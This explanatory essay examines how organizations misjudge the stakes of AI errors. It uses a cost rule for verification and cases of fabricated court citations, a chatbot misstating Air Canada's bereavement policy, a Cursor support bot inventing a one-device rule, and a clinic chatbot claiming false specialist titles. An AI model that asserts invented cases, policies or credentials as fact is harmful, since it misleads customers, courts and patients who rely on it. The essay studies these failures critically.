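# Why organizations misjudge which AI tasks have high-stakes truth requirements

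## How the cost of an error sets the need for truth

Law firms, airlines, hospitals and government departments use generative AI, software that writes text on request, to draft documents, summarize records and answer customers. Some of what it writes is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the true ones. How much an error matters depends on how people use the text. A wrong date in a colleague's retirement speech causes brief embarrassment. A wrong refund rule can cost a company money, and a wrong dose in a patient summary can seriously harm the patient. The organization that uses an AI system is its deployer, as distinct from the provider that builds or sells it. Deployers in law, customer service and medicine have several times given AI systems tasks where errors could cause serious losses or harm, and treated those tasks as routine.

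A truth requirement is how sure someone must be that a statement is true before using it for a given purpose. It rises with the stakes, meaning the loss that follows if someone relies on a false output, whoever bears that loss. Take a lawyer who asks a chatbot for ways to argue that a bankruptcy stops the clock on a passenger's claim against an airline, and gets an answer citing a court decision that does not exist. While the lawyer is still collecting ideas, the invented case does little harm. At worst, the lawyer wastes time looking for it. Once the lawyer cites it in a brief, an opponent has to hunt for it, a judge may weigh it, and the client's argument lacks support. How sure the lawyer needs to be depends on how the statement is used, and can't be determined from the topic (aviation law) or the tool (a chatbot) alone.

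Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws a related distinction between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion puts a claim forward as true, while a performative one is a statement that both sides know is not the speaker's own view. Brainstorming and writing a persuasive essay on request count as performative, so the honesty norms do not apply to them. This distinction covers only what the model may write. If a user later takes a line from a brainstorm and asserts it sincerely, the line must meet the truth requirement of that new use.

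A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is an AI output that presents something nonexistent, such as a case, a policy or a study, as real. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses a broader term, confabulation, for any false content that a system states with confidence. According to NIST, this happens because language models predict likely next words, and a likely sentence can be untrue. Reliance is acting on an output as if it were true, which is when NIST says the risk arises. Verification is checking an output against an independent source before anyone relies on it, so asking the same chatbot whether its answer was right does not count.

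### How sure is sure enough

The idea that more serious mistakes call for stronger evidence is older than AI. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How sure they need to be, he wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be." For example, we would demand very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound.

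Some philosophers objected that a scientist's job is only to report how probable a hypothesis is, and that other people decide whether the probability is high enough. Rudner answered that "the probability is p" is itself a hypothesis that the scientist must accept on incomplete evidence, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence is enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but rebuilds its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. The objection is less available to a deployer than to a scientist, because whoever files the brief or sends the refund answer has acted and cannot stop at a probability. Rudner's reply also applies to AI error rates, since "this chatbot is wrong 2% of the time" is also a claim that somebody may have accepted too easily.

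Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. The second question is more pressing for organizations using AI, because many never ask how sure they need to be.

### The checking rule

Rudner's principle gives a direction and no numbers. A simple comparison puts numbers on it. Verify when

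q × d × L > c

where

- q is the chance that the output is false,
- d is the chance that the check catches it if it is false,
- L is the loss if someone relies on the false output,
- c is the cost of the check.

The left side is the loss the check prevents on average, and the right side is the cost of the check, which the deployer pays whether or not the output was false.

Judges and factory engineers used versions of this comparison long before chatbots existed. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when the barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury it would cause, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Hand noted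 that the danger varies with place and time, so the same barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbor. Similarly, the same citation error is more dangerous in a legal brief.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming's factory version of the checking rule sets d at 100%. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a company should inspect every incoming part if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of a missed defect, and otherwise inspect none. One television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, when a bad circuit cost $30 to fix and only 15 in 100,000 were bad. The break-even share was 1 in 100, so the tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 per set of 60. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a missed mistake cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so it paid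 to check them all.

As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of the citations an AI system supplies are false, and that a check costs $5 of someone's time and catches 90% of the false ones. Multiplying q by d gives 0.018.

| Use of the citation (illustrative) | L | Loss prevented, q × d × L | Cost of check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief filed in court | $10,000 | $180 | $5 | Check |
| Break-even | about $278 | $5 | $5 | Either |
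| Internal note | $20 | $0.36 | $5 | Skip |

The break-even loss is $5 divided by 0.018, or about $278. Checking saves money only when an error would cost more than that.

A wrong guess about L can change the decision about whether to check, without anyone noticing. Suppose an associate reasonably skips the check on a citation in the internal note, and a week later a partner pastes that citation into the brief. The firm's expected loss is now $200, and the $5 check would have removed $180 of it.

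Wrong guesses about the error rate q matter most near the break-even point. For a client memo with L = $200, a 2% error rate makes the check worth $3.60, and the firm should skip it. If the true rate is 10%, the check is worth $18 and the firm should do it. For the brief, skipping the check makes sense only if fewer than about 1 citation in 1,800 is false. A lawyer could therefore be wrong about the error rate by a factor of ten and still decide correctly, and would wrongly skip the check only if they believed the tool almost never invents anything.

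A deployer can use the same arithmetic to decide how thorough a check to buy. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that pass work along a chain, contains a stepwise version of the rule, in which each move to a stricter check is justified only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. Suppose a $50 review catches 99% of false citations and the $5 check catches 90%. On the $10,000 brief, the additional $45 prevents only another $18 of expected loss. The $50 review justifies its extra cost once the stakes reach $25,000.

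Checking too much is also a mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. In 32 of them, the best choice was to skip the test. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered the later expected loss by 0.046.

### Where the numbers are soft

All four quantities are hard to know, and AI has changed some of them. Writing has become very cheap, but the cost of checking has not fallen as much. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to fact-check, the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI agent cost over 20 cents. That is still far less than the $5 in the example. If a 20-cent check still catches 90% of what is false, the break-even loss falls to about $11 and the internal note becomes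 worth checking.

Automatic checks often miss invented references. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for them. One that relies only on the DOI, the identifier that publishers give an article, caught 57% of the easiest fabrications and roughly 10% of the harder ones. When a check catches 10% of errors (d = 10%), the break-even loss is nine times what it is at 90%. Checkers also flag genuine references by mistake, and somebody has to clear them. If 20 of 1,000 references are false, a tool that catches 90% of the false ones but also flags 10% of the real ones raises 18 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. The labor of sorting them is part of the cost of checking, c, which is why *HALLMARK* finds that checking with language models is worthwhile mainly where fabrications are common or where a person reviews the flags anyway.

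Deming's rule assumes a steady defect rate, q. Papadakis, who applied the rule to cases from manufacturing, calls it a critical assumption that no batch from an out-of-control process reaches the inspector. Language models fit this assumption poorly because their error rate varies with the kind of request. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to check every reference that a model produces from memory, but only a 25% sample when a tool extracts the details from an actual paper. Under Deming's arithmetic, a partial check is never the cheapest way to catch errors at a known rate, but it does show whether the rate is still what one thought.

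If an AI system's output takes a lot of work to check, the system may also be the wrong choice for the job. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) concludes from long-term users' reports that such a tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working.

### Whose loss counts

In Deming's factory, one company pays for both the inspection and the missed defect, so it can use its own accounts to decide correctly whether to inspect. AI errors often harm people outside the organization that uses the AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 order sanctioning two New York lawyers over decisions that ChatGPT had invented, Judge Castel listed who is harmed by a fake case. The opposing party spends time and money exposing it, and the court loses time it needed for other matters. The client may go without arguments that real precedents would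 have supported. The reputations of judges and courts named on the bogus opinions may also suffer.

A deployer that counts only its own losses puts a smaller L into the rule. Suppose a false citation that gets through would cost the firm $200 but cost everyone, including the firm, $10,000 in total. A check that costs $5 then saves the firm only $3.60, so the firm skips it, even though it would save $180 overall. Hand's formula addresses this gap because its injury term includes harm to other people's vessels, and liability makes the owner pay for that harm. Where no court or regulator makes the deployer bear the losses of others, it can follow the rule and still check too little.

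### Sorting by stakes, and three ways to fail

Nobody works through this arithmetic for each sentence. Organizations sort instead. Advance classification means sorting AI uses by stakes before deployment, so that costlier safeguards go where errors cost more; the EU AI Act's risk classes are a legal form of it. Triage means sorting individual requests or outputs during use, to decide which get extra care. (A similar weighing of costs can tell an AI system when to answer and when to say that it does not know.)

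Some individuals roughly match their checking to the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% do so selectively and 11% never do. A quarter described deciding based on the consequences of an error. One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". It makes sense to check less when the stakes are low, but this statement confuses the likelihood of an error (q) with its consequences (L). An error is just as likely when little depends on it. A user who comes to think the tool is reliable because its mistakes haven't mattered much will carry a false estimate of q into the next serious task.

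A needed check can be missing for three reasons. Someone may have underestimated the stakes, like the associate whose note ended up in a brief, or underestimated the error rate, or judged both about right and still not done the check.

Steven Schwartz, who researched and wrote the filing in *Mata*, misjudged the error rate. After about 30 years in practice, he knew that a court filing matters. But he believed that ChatGPT could not make up cases, and if q is zero, the left side of the rule is zero however large L is. When he looked for one of the decisions and couldn't find it, he still put it before the court, reasoning that it might be unpublished or hard to get. His wrong q therefore worsened d as well, because a failed search doesn't expose an error if the person searching explains the result away. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found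 a milder version of this pattern among 319 knowledge workers. More confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking, Fortune (2025) reported, though the workers were describing their own behavior.

Clear cases of people simply skipping a check are harder to find. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* filing under penalty of perjury after reading it for flow and grammar, without opening any of the decisions it cited. But he also trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, which is a judgment about the error rate. Some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed are closer examples, since they said they always verify but admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. General ignorance of AI's mistakes is not a good explanation for such lapses. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents to a US survey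 in May 2025 thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The paper also cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Schwartz would have learned nothing new from a policy marking court filings as high-stakes, but he might have learned something from watching ChatGPT invent a case. An employee who knows both the stakes and the error rate but has forty citations to check by five o'clock needs more time or a faster way to check them.

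## Fabricated citations in court filings

Judges publish their decisions, so invented citations leave a better public record than most AI errors. The first widely known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge Castel decided on 22 June 2023. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such decisions, the filing cited at least six court opinions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the opinions, Mata's lawyers, Schwartz and LoDuca, stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly for failing to check the citations and partly for not admitting the problem after others raised it.

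Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two major US legal research services, at first added *Varghese* to their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed it within a few days.

### The count and who files

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether such errors were really an issue. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an early total of 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. By early April 2026 the total had passed 1,200 and Charlotin thought the rate was still rising, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir,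 October 2026) cites 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The newest count is 2,334, reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026).

The total keeps rising, but new cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. Some of it may instead reflect a delay in recording cases, because he keeps finding older decisions. The November figures imply about 1,400 cases up to the end of March, but his count at that time was only somewhat above 1,200, so he probably added up to 200 later. A delay of that size could explain much of the apparent drop in recent months. It affects the earlier drop from 462 to 435 less, but that drop is small.

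People without a lawyer file most of the fabricated citations. According to UNC Law Library, about 60% of the 1,058 US cases in the database in early June 2026 involved unrepresented litigants and 40% involved attorneys. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions, 78% of them involving self-represented litigants. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, and could not clearly classify the rest. Still, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 cases worldwide that involve licensed lawyers.

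In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 US cases, decided up to early October 2025, in which lawyers had submitted such filings. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices, 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and two firms had more than a thousand. Pfefferkorn also describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these figures don't show that small-firm lawyers are more careless.

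Government lawyers have also cited fabricated cases. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary web search, according to the passage quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI for legal research.

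### What the count leaves out

A fabricated citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it and a judge writes about it in a decision that Charlotin can find. Judges can miss fabricated citations. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia order in which a trial judge sided with a party whose citations were apparently fake. An appeals panel later vacated the order, but it would probably have stood if the losing side had not appealed. The recorded cases are also incomplete, since 54 of Macintosh Zheng's 111 decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying them.

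Some trackers also overcount. In *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision of 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two citations in her brief were fictitious and could not explain them, but denied that generative AI wrote that section. The court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident. Charlotin's database also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The count depends on the rules for including a case. In the first week of June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning label on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

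Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, up from near zero in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied federal complaints from people suing without a lawyer and flagged signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of those not written on a standard form. The flagged complaints contained more citations than others and courts dismissed them more often, though the dismissals could reflect weaker cases as much as false citations.

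### Are the caught lawyers outliers?

Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one documented problem per 41,000 US cases. The database then held about 955 US cases, and roughly 40 million had been filed in the US since January 2023. On this view, the lawyers who get caught are outliers, and the profession as a whole is using AI safely.

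One in 41,000 is too low, because many of those 40 million cases will have involved no AI and because, as Clio acknowledges, some fabrications went unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the cases contained an AI-assisted filing and that courts reported a tenth of the fabrications. The rate would then be about 1 in 420, which is a hundred times higher, but bad filings would still be uncommon.

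The objection that bad filings are rare may well be correct, but it doesn't follow that lawyers can stop checking. The count covers only the errors that remained after lawyers reviewed their drafts. A lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it before filing never appears in any database. The checking rule depends on q, the chance that a citation is false before anyone has checked it, and estimating q requires testing the models.

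### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model was once the default for free users, so unrepresented litigants and many attorneys probably used it. The prompts asked for the kinds of documents that had got people into trouble in real courts. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. They did not count a real case cited for something it never held, so the true error rates are higher.

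The rate of false citations fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The average document had about eleven citations. If false citations were spread randomly, at least one would appear in about 13% of documents at the GPT-4o rate and about 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Those cases take longer to verify.

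GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the best models of late 2026 do much better on the nearest comparable test. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law questions and checked the statute sections they cited from memory.

| Model | Material | False citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | US court documents | about 25% |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | US court documents | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | US court documents | 6.57% |
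| GLM 5.3 Flash | Thai statutes | 14.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Thai statutes | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Thai statutes | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Thai statutes | 0.03% (1 of 3,692) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Thai statutes | 0.02% (1 of 4,940) |

The two halves of the table come from different tests, and a country's statutes contain less to memorize than millions of US court decisions. The Thai results therefore can't show how often Claude Fable 5.2 would invent an American case, but they do show that the choice of model matters a great deal. GLM 5.3 Flash, a current model, invented about one section in seven, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. Lawyers can infer little about one tool's reliability from their experience with another.

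Measured hallucination rates also depend on the list of cases used to check citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written legal text against two snapshots of one national court registry, built ten weeks apart. The rate was 15–21% with one snapshot and 0.1–1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Most of the citations flagged as hallucinated were presumably to real decisions missing from the snapshot that gave the higher rate.

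If the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 carried over to US cases, a $5 check that catches 90% of false citations would prevent only about $1.82 of expected loss per citation on a brief with $10,000 at stake, less than the check costs. A 20-cent automatic lookup would still be worth buying. This calculation covers only whether a case exists, and other errors are common. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, someone had used a real authority for a point it does not support.

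Demir also tested how readily models make that mistake by having six of them read passages from court opinions and pick what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 passages, the right holding was not listed and the correct answer was "none of these", but the models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of them. Most of the six were inexpensive models from 2026, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Looking up whether the case exists has a d of zero for this kind of error. Hicks instead recommends reading the cited case carefully, which costs far more than 20 cents.

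### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, which ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* calls one of the country's oldest and most prestigious firms, does not fit well with another version of the outlier argument, that only careless or badly informed lawyers file fabricated citations.

On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026), the liquidators were trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to compensate scam victims. The motion sought immediate temporary protection, some of it without notice to the other side. A judge asked to rule before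 hearing from the opponent depends heavily on the accuracy of the papers.

The motion contained what the firm later called AI hallucinations. In its letter to the court, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion and 21 paragraphs of other papers in the case. The errors included case citations with the wrong volume, page or year, and quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. The firm believed that the errors in the other papers, including the wrong titles for a UN report and an Amnesty International report, were unrelated to AI. It did not say which errors in the motion came from AI and which came from people.

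The firm's lawyers could not get access to generative AI tools until they had completed two training modules, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training covered invented citations, inaccurate quotations, and what had happened to lawyers in earlier cases, and it told people to "trust nothing and verify everything." The office manual required lawyers to independently check every citation they received from an AI program. The firm wrote that its AI policies "were not followed" in preparing the motion.

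The firm's separate review of legal citations, which it requires whether or not anyone has used AI, then missed both the AI errors and the manual ones. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented debtors on the other side, found them. Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the problem on the evening of Thursday 16 April, a week after the filing. He called Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologize, and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on Saturday 18 April. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* notes that Boies Schiller's own lawyers had apologized earlier in the year for failing to catch a co-counsel's AI error in a case against Amazon.

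This failure looks most like one in which people knew they should check and did not. The firm can hardly have underestimated the stakes of an emergency motion, and its training shows that it did not underestimate the error rate either. But the letter describes only what the firm taught, not what the person using the tool believed. That person may have finished both modules and still come to trust the tool after months of good answers, which would be a wrong estimate of q. The reviewers may not have known that AI had supplied any of the citations.

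The review also suggests that d, the chance that a check catches an error, was low. If the reviewers had caught nine in ten flawed paragraphs and missed 21, there would have been about 210 to begin with, but the last correction in the motion is at paragraph 60. So either the review hardly took place or the reviewers did not open each case at the cited page. Above the Law argues that no policy can replace people who print out the cases and go through them line by line. It also suggests that editors become less strict once AI has done the earlier steps, which is plausible, but the Sullivan & Cromwell letter contains no evidence for it.

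Schwartz, by contrast, told the court he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, and Pfefferkorn found that many lawyers in her sample had not understood that AI tools make mistakes. Two training modules might well have prevented those filings, but they did not prevent Sullivan & Cromwell's. Training also failed to prevent the filing in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026. The lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a policy on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, after learning that quotations in his brief did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm.

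### Sanctions and new rules

Penalties vary widely. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be a record, according to OPB. Some orders make the lawyer cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a lawyer's case over false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

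Courts have been unreceptive to the argument that most of a filing was sound. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, counsel in the *LeTennier* appeal in New York pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the 23 fake ones, many of which counsel had filed after learning of the problem. Judges sometimes treat the attorneys who sign a filing differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules but did not fine the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute.

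Lawyers already had a duty to verify what they file. In *State v. Smith* the Nebraska Supreme Court repeated that it applies whether or not they use AI, removed the two fictitious citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. Several courts and bars are now writing the duty out:

- Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026, so that filings must verify that the legal authorities in them exist and are accurately cited.
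- California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. Its State Bar, Demir reports, has proposed making lawyers check that every authority they cite is real and accurate.
- Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that none of its citations, quotations or holdings is made up.
- Ontario makes parties certify that every case they cite is authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose the use of generative AI.

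Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation-checking tool and so has a stake in the question, argues that the Canadian rules miss the central problem. A judge learns from disclosure that someone used AI, but not whether the cases are real. A person who doesn't know that AI invents cases will sign the certificate in good faith. This is a serious weakness where most offenders have no lawyer, although the form could include a warning that AI tools make up cases.

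The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's manual already told its lawyers to check every citation from an AI program, much as Florida's rule now does. A court rule adds a penalty from outside the firm, which may persuade some people who would otherwise skip the check, but it gives them no extra time to do it.

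## Customer-service answers that bind or embarrass the company

A customer-service chatbot's answer reaches the customer immediately, and the customer may act on it within minutes, whereas the person who signs a law firm's brief can check it before it goes to the judge. The company has to check the chatbot's answers when it tests the system, or have the software check each one.

Companies tend to describe a chatbot's task as answering questions, which sounds like passing on information. But many customers ask what the company will do for them, such as whether it refunds a fare or how many devices a subscription covers, and the answers state the company's terms. Customers can't tell whether an answer comes from a policy document or a language model made it up. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that an invented policy in a company's own support channel carries the same authority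 as a real one, for the customer and later for a court.

A customer-service answer can bind a business through apparent authority, the rule that a business must keep its agent's promise if the business led the customer to believe the agent could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this rule to chatbots, using an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 in which a chat assistant made up an 80% discount and the customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The post is weak evidence that this happened, but it clearly shows how a reply can become an offer.

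### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. But the answer also linked to an Air Canada page stating that the airline does not consider bereavement requests after the trip.

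Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

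| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a business serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own web page contradicted it |
| The airline was negligent | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer | A customer has no reason to know that one part of the site is accurate and another is not |
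| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on contract terms in its tariff but never submitted the relevant text.

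Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. Two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favor, account for the difference.

The decision does not establish what technology the chatbot used, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The case is often cited as an AI hallucination, and PYMNTS calls the refund policy "fabricated", but the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the reply in advance. Whether the reply was prewritten makes little difference to liability, since Rivers held the airline responsible for both static pages and chatbot answers. It matters more to the size of the harm, because a prewritten reply would have misled everyone who asked the same question.

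The decision also doesn't show whether anyone at Air Canada had considered beforehand what a wrong answer about fares could cost. Five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) sent other legal scholars a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

### Cursor's one-device rule

A company can also lose customers over a wrong answer even if nobody sues. In April 2025, people using Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and soon received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot, citing a rule that Cursor did not have. According to eWeek, Sam wrote that each subscription was meant for a single device and called this "a core security feature".

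According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user did not suspect that Sam was a bot and described the exchange on Reddit. Other users took the post as official confirmation of a new policy, which would have disrupted the routine of any programmer who works on several machines. Some said they were canceling, and the original poster wrote that their workplace was dropping Cursor altogether. Three hours later, a Cursor representative replied, "We have no such policy", and blamed the support bot (aiglobaltech, 2025).

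The real cause was a bug that logged people out on slow connections, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. So the user was asking about something no policy explained. A human agent could have made the same guess, but could also have asked an engineer. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Fortune that without the right constraints an AI system will "confidently" fill such gaps with unsupported information.

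Cursor fixed the bug, and its co-founder Michael Truell apologized and announced refunds for affected users. The company also began labeling AI-written support replies, Particle.news reports. A label may make customers more skeptical, but they still have to find the right answer elsewhere. These accounts don't show whether Cursor had judged the risk before it let the bot answer customers.

### A clinic that saw no reason to take precautions

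There is some evidence of what one German company, Aesthetify, thought before its chatbot gave false answers. The company offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors, known from a reality show as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, work there as doctors. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, although neither man had completed any specialist training, and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it said the men held two other specialist titles, neither of which exists.

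The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify argued that a prudent business would have had no reason, before the complaint, to make sure that the chatbot answered these questions correctly. It said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications.

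A defendant has an obvious motive to say this. But if it is true, the company inferred that the answers would be accurate because the source texts were, and so misjudged the error rate (q in the checking rule). The website had at some point advertised that some of its other doctors, past or present, held a specialist title in plastic surgery, and the model may have transferred that title to the directors.

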